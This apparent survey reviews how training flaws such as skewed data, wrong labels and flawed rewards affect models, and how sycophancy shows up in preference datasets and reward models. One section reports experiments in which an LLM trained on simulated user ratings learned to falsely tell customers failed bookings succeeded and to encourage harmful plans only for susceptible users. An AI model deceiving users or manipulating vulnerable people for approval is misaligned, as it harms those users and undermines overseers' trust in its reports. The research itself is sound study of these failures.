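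Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the model increased the share of the more common sex by an average of 5 percentage points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any increase. Where one sex made up more than 70% of the examples, the average increase was 7 points. A second model, which listed the objects in everyday photographs, increased the skew by about 4 points.

Zhao and colleagues found these skews in their data rather than planting them. They compared the training pictures with the model's predictions for different pictures, assuming that both sets had the same mix of people. Their measure, which Wang and Russakovsky later replaced, cannot show whether the model guessed the person's sex from the activity or the activity from the person's sex.

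They also tested a remedy that adjusts the predictions for a whole batch of pictures until each activity's gender ratio is within 5 points of the ratio in the training data. On test pictures, it cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. But for cooking, it raised the share of men only from 16% to 20%. The method aims to reproduce the skew in the training data, so complete success would have brought the share back to 33%.

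### When a model exaggerates a planted correlation

Hall and colleagues sorted classes of pictures into two halves, "positive" and "negative", and trained networks to tell them apart. They controlled the skew by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to which half a picture belonged to.

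The networks consistently amplified the correlation unless it was absent or perfect, since an absent correlation left nothing to amplify and a perfect one could not get stronger. Amplification usually increased with the strength of the correlation until the correlation was nearly perfect.

The amplification was greatest early in training. The network soon did well on pictures that fitted the correlation and badly on those that broke it, because inversion was easier to spot than the object. As the network learned to recognise the objects, amplification declined, then rose slightly near the end. The researchers then swapped the two tasks, so that the network had to detect inversion while the object served as the group. Early training now weakened the correlation. In a third test, they blended two photographs, one showing the group and the other the class. Amplification appeared only when the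 group photograph dominated the blend.

These results give developers another reason not to stop training as soon as average accuracy looks good. The smallest and largest networks amplified bias more than those in between, so the results do not support just choosing the largest network available. Networks trained on very little data amplified less, probably because they had not learned the correlation, and beyond a certain point adding more data also reduced amplification. The penalty on large weights that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that maximised accuracy, so a developer may have to accept lower accuracy to reduce amplification. All these results come from two-way image classification with an artificial group, and Hall and colleagues say that language models and recommenders need their own tests.

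### Captions that do not match prompts

Image generators seem to amplify bias much more. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, a generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. They asked it for pictures of people in 62 occupations, using four short prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared the percentage of women in the generated pictures, $G$, with the percentage in training pictures whose captions named the occupation, $T$:

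$$\text{amplification}=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The distance from an even split grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics but only 30% of those of male mechanics. Mechanic captions that leave out gender, as the prompts did, therefore come with a larger share of pictures of men than mechanic captions in general. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions did not mention gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

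Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that matched more closely:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

A fairer comparison removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The last row understates the model's amplification because many of those captions specify a man or a woman, and the model nearly always drew the gender specified. For captions that didn't specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points. It also depended on the prompt's wording. With both restrictions in place, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

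The finding changes the explanation for the skew, but someone who types "engineer" still gets pictures in which one engineer in ten is a woman. Changing how the generator learns would do little to reduce the part of the skew that comes from captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting the training captions to resemble what users type. Their percentages depend on software that estimates gender from faces, and they left out occupations where the skew reversed between the training pictures and the generated ones.

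### Wrong labels in one group of patients

Label errors are easier to plant than skew, because researchers can change the labels without changing the pictures. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) varied the amount of label error and measured how well calibrated the models were for each group. For the same level of label error, the percentage change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times as large for the minority group as for the majority.

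In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied how the effect of biased labels depends on the size of the mislabelled group. They used about 192,000 mammograms, which radiologists had graded from A (mostly fatty tissue) to D (mostly dense), and trained networks to tell low density (A or B) from high (C or D). In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the grade C patients as low density, so roughly 27% of that group's high-density patients were wrongly labelled low density.

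The researchers grouped the images by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly from the image. For comparison, they also divided the images at random into three groups that no network could tell apart.

The network gives each image a score, and images that score above a chosen threshold count as dense. Stanley and colleagues set the threshold so that the network would flag 10% of the images labelled low density in a separate validation set. They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels that had the same errors as the training data. The table shows the share of truly dense images in the mislabelled group that the network flagged.

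| Mislabelled group | Share of all images | No wrong labels | Wrong labels in training only | Wrong labels in training and validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |
| Random third | 33.3% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |

When the errors were in a small group, nearly all of the drop in performance was in that group. With Fujifilm images mislabelled, the network still caught 91.4% of dense Hologic images, so checking only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. When the errors were in one of three random groups, performance fell about equally in all three because the network could not link the errors to one group.

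The drop to 51.8% for Hologic came mainly from the threshold. For every 100 Hologic images that were truly low density, the flawed records contained about 27 dense ones mislabeled as low. A network that caught 90% of those 27 would appear to have a false positive rate of 19%, even with no real false positives. Bringing that rate down to 10% required raising the threshold until the network missed about half of the dense images. Correct validation labels eliminated almost all of the drop.

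They did much less for the small groups, because the threshold depends mostly on the Hologic images. But the network's false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, so it had become less likely to classify them as positive, not simply less accurate. A lower threshold for Fujifilm images alone might therefore recover much of the loss, but Stanley and colleagues did not test this. They also used a single error rate in one direction and assumed that the radiologists' original grades were correct.

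### Corrections for known error rates

One remedy is to find and fix the wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues developed a method that estimates how changing a single training label would affect the gap between groups on a test set, so that people can recheck the most influential labels first. It was 10–40% better than the alternatives at finding examples that improve the model's results for the groups. Errors in the test labels also distorted the measured gaps, so the method needs a test set with checked labels.

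Other methods leave the labels unchanged and correct for their errors mathematically. In "forward correction", the model estimates the true chance $p$, and the earlier formula for wrong labels converts this estimate into the chance of a positive record. Training then compares the converted chance with the actual records. This lets the model learn $p$ from flawed records if the developer knows the error rates for each group.

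Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, tested seven ways of training, including this one, on eight datasets. They wanted a given score to mean the same thing in every group. In the earlier example where doctors missed 40% of group B's illnesses, a score of 0.42 means a 42% chance of illness in group A but a 70% chance in group B. They prove that making scores agree with the recorded labels in every group generally produces such a mismatch when the groups' labels have different error rates. They therefore added a penalty that grows when a person's group would still help predict the true label once the score is known.

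For four of the datasets, the researchers planted errors in only one group's labels. In the table, the first number in each cell measures how well the model ranks people, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The second is the average gap between what a score means in one group and what it means overall, so lower is better. The researchers gave the correction methods the true error rates and chose settings using correct validation labels.

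| What the model predicts | Ordinary training | Forward correction | Correction plus penalty | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | 0.731 / 0.040 | 0.801 / 0.038 | 0.802 / 0.019 | 0.854 / 0.003 |
| Income of $50,000 or more | 0.899 / 0.029 | 0.887 / 0.024 | 0.887 / 0.023 | 0.919 / 0.013 |
| Violent crime rate | 0.741 / 0.075 | 0.788 / 0.056 | 0.797 / 0.052 | 0.825 / 0.046 |
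| Passing the bar exam | 0.581 / 0.108 | 0.436 / 0.097 | 0.664 / 0.075 | 0.838 / 0.018 |

The combination narrowed the gap on all four datasets but never did as well as training on correct labels. Correction alone improved the ranking on two datasets and worsened it on the other two. A model can have a small gap and still not be useful. Among the models trained on flawed bar exam labels, the one with the smallest gap (0.050) had a ranking score of 0.257, far worse than guessing.

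These conditions were also favourable because developers rarely know the true error rates. When Zhang and colleagues estimated the rates from the flawed data instead, the penalty still generally narrowed the gap, but it helped overall performance less. The method also assumes that, within a group, every case with the same true label is equally likely to be mislabelled. This assumption fails if, for example, doctors miss mild illnesses more often than severe ones.

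Developers often deal with a small group by reweighting, which counts each of its examples several times. In the medical test where group A supplied 90% of the patients, counting each patient in group B nine times would have the same effect on the shared threshold as an even split. But reweighting adds no new patients, so a separate threshold for group B would be no easier to estimate. Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues made the groups equal in size before they planted the errors, yet ordinary training on the income-band data still produced a gap of 0.040, compared with 0.003 for correct labels.

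### Simulated users who reward bad answers

In experiments on rewards, the planted flaw is a user who approves of the wrong thing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on the responses with especially good or bad ratings, had it write new ones, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The method works with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses, which are easier for companies to collect than comparisons between responses.

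The researchers built four settings. In one, people brought personal problems to a support chatbot, and some of them wanted encouragement for a harmful plan. In the others, the model gave advice on risky choices, discussed politics, or tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Before training, the model almost always behaved well, apart from some of its advice and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it supported harmful plans, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. This behaviour became more extreme as training continued.

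In the booking experiment, the simulated customers could not see that the tool had failed, so they rewarded false reports of success and tended to punish honest reports of the error. Even careful customers might do the same with the same information.

In the support setting, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that those users would reward harmful encouragement. When just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while still answering everyone else appropriately. This also happened when the background did not describe the user as easily led.

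The formula for preference training helps explain why the other 98% of users gave so little protection. It reweights the responses to each prompt separately, so if the prompt shows which kind of user is asking, good feedback from other users need not affect the answer. Williams and colleagues used a different algorithm, but the principle is similar.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Adding standard safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model as a judge to remove conversations it rated harmful often helped. In the support and political settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful examples, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the judge let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model began to talk customers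 out of booking instead. The judge's instructions matter too, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* traces the pressure toward sycophancy during training to how the judge's rubric is specified.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety examples improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour in the support setting remained. When made to write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, so reading the reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem either.

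The researchers chose the 2% themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many real users would reward such answers. They also call the advice setting unrealistic, because its simulated users had a good experience whenever they made the harmful choice. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but cite work by other researchers that found similar effects with human raters in lower-stakes tasks.

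### Warmth and accuracy

A developer may also train directly for a quality that users like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the training set contained 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each one in a warmer style, with instructions not to change the facts. The training used no user ratings, so the experiment tests the effect of warmth, not of approval itself.

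The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers. The warm models' error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

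Several checks point to warmth as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length lowered the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across the test conditions, these cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below.

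*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes part of this explanation. It used controls trained on the same data and attributes much of the loss of accuracy to the change in training data rather than to the warm rewriting. The cold models do not fully rule this out, because the conversations might make a model less accurate while a terse style makes it more accurate, and the two effects could cancel out. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold responses may differ in more than warmth.

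Both sets of experiments still found drawbacks. In the later work, reinforcement learning aimed at empathy made models more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and at being honest about users' beliefs. The size of the effect varied by task, model and training method. Adapting the tone to the task improved honesty and reduced sycophancy more than uniform warmth did, though uniform warmth increased empathy more consistently. The 7.4 points are therefore best read as the result of one training setup.

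### Competing for an audience

Sellers and campaigns want audiences to prefer their message to a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In the version shown here, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

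After training, each model competed against its untrained version. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or unsupported claims.

| Task | Model | Contests won by the trained model | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
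| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Flagged messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. They emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so gaining popularity does not always require false claims.

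After training, Qwen's sales pitches contained more false claims but were hardly more popular. El and Zou compared trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the increase in false claims may come from additional training of any kind. A comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much.

Real people also judged Llama's sales pitches, as a check on the simulated audience. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation, so the simulated customers predicted the average appeal of these pitches well. The check did not cover politics or social media, and it does not show whether people would have noticed the false claims.

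### Which flaw does the most damage

The experiments measure different harms, so the three kinds of flaw cannot be ranked on a single scale. Relative to the number of flawed records, the greatest damage came from flaws concentrated in a small group that the model could recognise. The wrong Fujifilm labels affected about 0.35% of all the mammograms but lowered sensitivity for that group by 17 points. In the support chatbot, bad feedback from 2% of users was enough to produce harmful answers for those users. Both flaws were nearly invisible in averages. By comparison, training on skewed pictures typically added a few points to a skew that was already large.

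The damage from flawed rewards can keep growing, unlike the damage from skewed data or wrong labels. A fixed share of one-sided label errors moves the model's threshold by a limited amount, and a model trained for longer may eventually rely less on a misleading correlation. Training on approval has the model produce new responses and reinforces whatever gets better ratings, including behaviour that was rare or absent in its first answers.

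The remedies that worked best for labels used information from outside the flawed records, such as correct validation labels or known error rates. Batch adjustment reduced amplification in image labelling with almost no loss of accuracy, but it could only bring the skew back to its original level. No remedy Williams and colleagues tried was reliable in all four settings. An AI judge supplies outside information only about the failures it can detect.

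The use of simulated users limits the reward experiments more than the small size of the models does. Researchers decide what these users know and like, so the experiments show what a model may learn from such feedback, not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the warmth effect appeared in GPT-4o, but none of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective. However, when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps instead of one or two, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training.

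## What is found in human labels and preference datasets

In the planted-bias experiments, researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them. Real datasets seldom come with trusted answers to check against, so auditors often measure how much people agree on the labels. This gives only a rough idea of how many are wrong.

### Agreement and error

HH-RLHF is a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers produced the helpfulness part of the data by chatting with a language model and, at each turn, picking the more helpful and honest of two replies. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

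Agreement of 63% between researchers and workers is compatible with very different error rates. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the workers' labels were wrong. If both groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about three-quarters of the time, because 0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63. If neither reply was better in most pairs and people chose by taste, hardly any of the labels were wrong.

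Some labels look wrong. Workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that "lying isn't helpful". Anthropic did not expect them to check many facts, and it selected them for the quality of their conversations rather than the quality of their judgments. At one point, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so any leaning they shared could affect most of the dataset.

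### Labellers' ethnicity and sex

Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, tested whether labels depend on who gives them. They recruited 98 people, 14 from each of seven ethnic groups, with equal numbers of women and men. Each person saw 14 portraits, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex, and estimated each sitter's income on a scale from low to high. Participants also rated each sitter on four traits that psychologists use to describe stereotypes, including warmth, competence and status.

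Labellers of different ethnicities gave different estimates of income, competence and status. The labeller's sex made little difference beyond a small effect on competence ratings. The ethnicity and sex of the person pictured affected every rating, and estimated income correlated strongly with perceived status (0.78). There was no clear sign that labellers of different ethnicities ranked the pictured groups differently on income. The labellers seem to have largely shared the same stereotypes. If so, a more diverse set of labellers would not have removed those stereotypes from the labels.

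The effect of the labeller's ethnicity on income estimates was barely significant (p = 0.04). The researchers ran 40 such tests, and about two would reach that level by chance if there were no real effects. Each combination of ethnicity and sex had only four portraits, so a few unusual faces could produce a difference between groups. The researchers compared the estimates with one another, not with the sitters' actual incomes, so they could not tell how much of a difference was error.

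In a second task, which did have right answers, another 210 people drew boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in ten street photographs. Accuracy again differed with the labeller's ethnicity, but not with sex. Stereotypes about people are unlikely to explain this result, and the researchers did not identify the cause. They warn against concluding that some groups are better at labelling in general. People had also drawn the "correct" boxes used to measure accuracy, but the conclusions held when the researchers used boxes from randomly chosen participants instead.

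Haliburton and colleagues did not train a model, so they cannot say how much of these differences a model would learn. They warn that a model can appear less accurate than it is if one group labels the training pictures and another labels the test pictures.

### When disagreement is not an error

Labels for offensive language also depend on the labeller. Haliburton and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's ethnicity and political conservatism affected how toxic they judged a text to be. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research which found that language datasets match the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people better than those of others. A phrase that is ordinary in African American English may also seem hostile to a labeller who does not speak that dialect, though the earlier experiment on tweets in the dialect does not show how common these mistakes are.

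Developers usually keep the majority's label and discard the rest as noise. Suppose 40% of people find a certain phrase offensive. A majority of three randomly chosen labellers will call it offensive about 35% of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so only about 2% of the time. Hiring more labellers therefore makes the majority vote more reliable but removes the minority's view almost completely. This improves the dataset if the 40% have misread the phrase, but makes it less accurate if the phrase really does offend them.

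In *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (2025), Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues compared majority voting with four training methods that keep the disagreement between labellers. One of these, soft labelling, trains the model to give "offensive" a probability of one third if one labeller in three chose it. They tested the methods on social media posts with three labels each, and on requests for legal help that practising lawyers had sorted by area of law. The lawyers often disagreed, and the charity that received the requests confirmed that many of these disagreements were valid.

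Keeping the disagreement significantly improved overall performance in six of eight comparisons on each dataset. The researchers measured fairness by how evenly a model performed on cases inside and outside each group, such as requests from older people and from everyone else. Fairness improved on the legal requests but mostly did not change significantly on the posts. The gain on the legal requests appears to come from the minority labels. Fairness rose and then levelled off as the researchers gradually moved from near-majority voting toward giving those labels more weight.

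How much the methods help depends on how a developer defines fairness. Kurniawan and colleagues recalculated their scores with many random weightings of the groups and categories. For most combinations of model and method, keeping the disagreement between labellers did not harm fairness in over 70% of these weightings. When the weightings gave priority to the groups the model served worst, the share fell to about half. The researchers also scored models against the full spread of labels. This may favour methods trained on that spread, although they note that majority voting has beaten many such methods under the same scoring.

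These methods can only preserve the views of the people the developer asked. If all three labellers misunderstand a dialect and choose the same wrong label, soft labelling reproduces that label exactly.

### The choices that raters are offered

Preference data are also limited because raters can only choose among the replies they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested how much this matters. The researchers took prompts from an existing preference dataset, had an AI judge choose the replies that best expressed given values, such as traditional or secular ones, and trained language models on those choices. When the replies were independent samples, even from 21 different models, the trained models hardly moved toward the chosen values and beat the original models only about half the time. When a single model wrote four replies at once, with instructions to represent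 diverse values, the win rate rose to roughly 70–90% for the methods that retrained the model.

The judge's preferences were the same in both cases, but the replies in the first set differed too little for the judge to choose between them. The same problem could arise with agreement, because a rater who would have liked a tactful correction cannot choose one if both replies agree with the user.

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people.

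### Whether raters prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, mostly by researchers at Anthropic, looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. The researchers had the language model GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from all the features together. It correctly predicted the choice in 71.3% of new pairs, about the same accuracy as a much larger reward model trained on the same data.

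A single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points when the other features were held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The workers also favored truthful replies, and these two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

The researchers tested that conflict with 266 common misconceptions. A reward model used in training Anthropic's Claude 2, itself trained on a mix of human and AI judgments, scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that also explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who had not written the prompts and could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably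 as the misconceptions became harder. The tests were demanding because the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts for its high reward.

### A grader that checks the user's claim

A preference for replies that match the user's beliefs is harmless when those beliefs are correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore built an automated grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is true. It first assigns the claim one of seven labels, such as valid, invalid, contested or unverifiable. It then rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). If the claim needed correction and the reply did not challenge it, the grader records inappropriate agreement.

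In one example, a landlord has ignored mould that made the user's daughter ill, and the user plans to use several fake accounts to ruin his ratings. A sycophantic reply sympathises and goes along with the plan. A better reply also sympathises, but distinguishes an honest review from fake ones and suggests reporting the landlord to the housing authorities. The grader matched the human majority on 92% of 299 test cases and an expert panel's judgment on 93% of another 99 cases.

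The team applied the grader to HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare replies from different models. They kept only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out ties.

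| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable reply won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and argue that it undermines the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But the gaps are small partly because many pairs of replies are equally agreeable. When the replies differed, people in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60–40 preference that strong optimisation turned into near-certain agreement in the earlier calculations.

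The 59% is only loosely comparable with those calculations because it includes agreement with correct claims. For inappropriate agreement alone, the gaps were 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In pairs where exactly one reply agreed inappropriately, people chose that reply about 58%, 55% and 50% of the time, respectively. The more agreeable reply may also have been clearer or better written, and unlike the earlier study of HH-RLHF, this one did not control for those features. Raters also tended to reject replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim, so part of the preference for agreement was justified.

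The grader makes mistakes too. The team repeated much of the analysis with two other AI graders, and the three agreed only moderately on which replies were inappropriate. One flagged 42% of the same set of replies and another flagged 31%. With all three, the gap was still positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment. If a grader's mistakes about which reply is more agreeable are random, they shrink the measured gap, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

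The nine researchers did this work at Meta, which develops language models, and three of them helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the best result. Meta therefore has an interest in the conclusion that well-designed preference data cause little sycophancy. However, all three graders came from other companies, and the paper includes poor results for Meta's own models.

### Small averages and large local gaps

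The average hides large differences between kinds of claim. These are the gaps, in percentage points, for some of them:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
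| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserve agreement. In Chatbot Arena, the largest gap in this table is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where a good reply would disagree. Even a large gap has little effect on the average if the kind of claim is rare. For example, if invalid moral claims made up 5% of the comparisons, a gap of 23.4 points on those claims and 7.8 points on all others would give the overall gap of 8.6 points.

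Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Among Community Alignment's American raters, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 points for contested claims that users made about themselves. Some of these figures are imprecise because the table includes any kind of claim with more than 100 comparisons, and with so few, chance alone can shift a gap by about 15 points. The +10.1 comes from only about 125 choices, and the team split each choice into three pairs.

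A weak average gives little protection because preference training acts on each prompt separately. A reward model that can recognise an invalid moral claim can learn the preference that applies there, but one that cannot may learn from the many valid claims that agreement is generally good and apply this to false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose checking a dataset for such local gaps and rebalancing it before training, but they did not train a model to test this.

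Raters also preferred agreeable replies more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was 21.8 points for such users and 13.4 points for those who invited criticism. For invalid claims by users who invited criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

### Raters who wrote the prompt

In the two datasets with the larger gaps, people rated replies to their own prompts. This seems to fit the untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that such raters favour agreement more than independent ones do. But the raters in Community Alignment were not independent either, because although they started some conversations from prepared prompts, they wrote the other opening prompts and every later prompt themselves.

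The datasets differ in many other ways that could explain the contrast. Community Alignment raters chose among four replies instead of two, and in the first turn the developers had designed three of the four to express different values. Their conversations also contained more moral questions, and the raters made more claims about themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were members of the public comparing models, while HH-RLHF's raters were paid workers playing the part of users. Language is a less likely explanation, since the gap in the English part of Community Alignment was only 0.7 points.

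A better test would compare prepared prompts with ones the raters wrote themselves in Community Alignment, where the same people rated both. It would still need to match the prompts by topic and by how often the user was wrong. In the misconception experiment, crowdworkers sometimes preferred sycophantic replies to other people's mistakes, so the bias can occur even when raters did not write the prompt.

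### Rubrics and user profiles

Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge that follows a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values from about 3,600 as likely to make such a judge favour sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness. A language model then wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

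The researchers used each rubric to train a copy of a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral judge. The 3-point gap between opposites was still growing when training ended, up from 0.3 points at step 10 and 1.7 at step 500. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy, but it cannot show how often this happens because of how the values were selected.

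Sycophancy can also increase without further training when an assistant receives a profile of the user along with the question, as many do. Researchers wrote 3,298 test messages for invented users and gave them to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

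Adding somebody else's profile had little effect, so the increase did not come merely from adding a paragraph about a person. A long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced inappropriate agreement, but a long personal conversation raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different invented user. When a long conversation separated the profile from the question, the profile's effect shrank to between 1.8 and 3.9 points. The team expects smaller effects for real users, whose profiles are less tidy and whose questions are not written to match their profiles.

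The profile effect is the largest that the team measured in a model's behaviour, but this does not show that human preferences are a minor cause of sycophancy. The study of preference data did not include training a model on that data, so there is no comparable number for its effect. The models without a profile may already have learned some of their sycophancy from preference data.

### Biases in finished reward models

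Audits of reward models show which preferences remain after a developer turns comparisons into scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them among the best available at the time. To test for agreement with the user, they used only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt, sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

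| Reward model | Favoured the user's wrong answer | Favoured the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The results show that reward models can score a user's wrong answer above the right one, even when they score the right one highest without the suggestion. But a preference for agreement does not explain all of the first column. DeBERTa often scored another answer above the right one even when the user suggested the right one, so any added suggestion seems to disturb its ranking. The figures are not directly comparable with the 30–40% of prompts on which Shapira and colleagues found higher average rewards for agreement, because the two tests counted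 different things.

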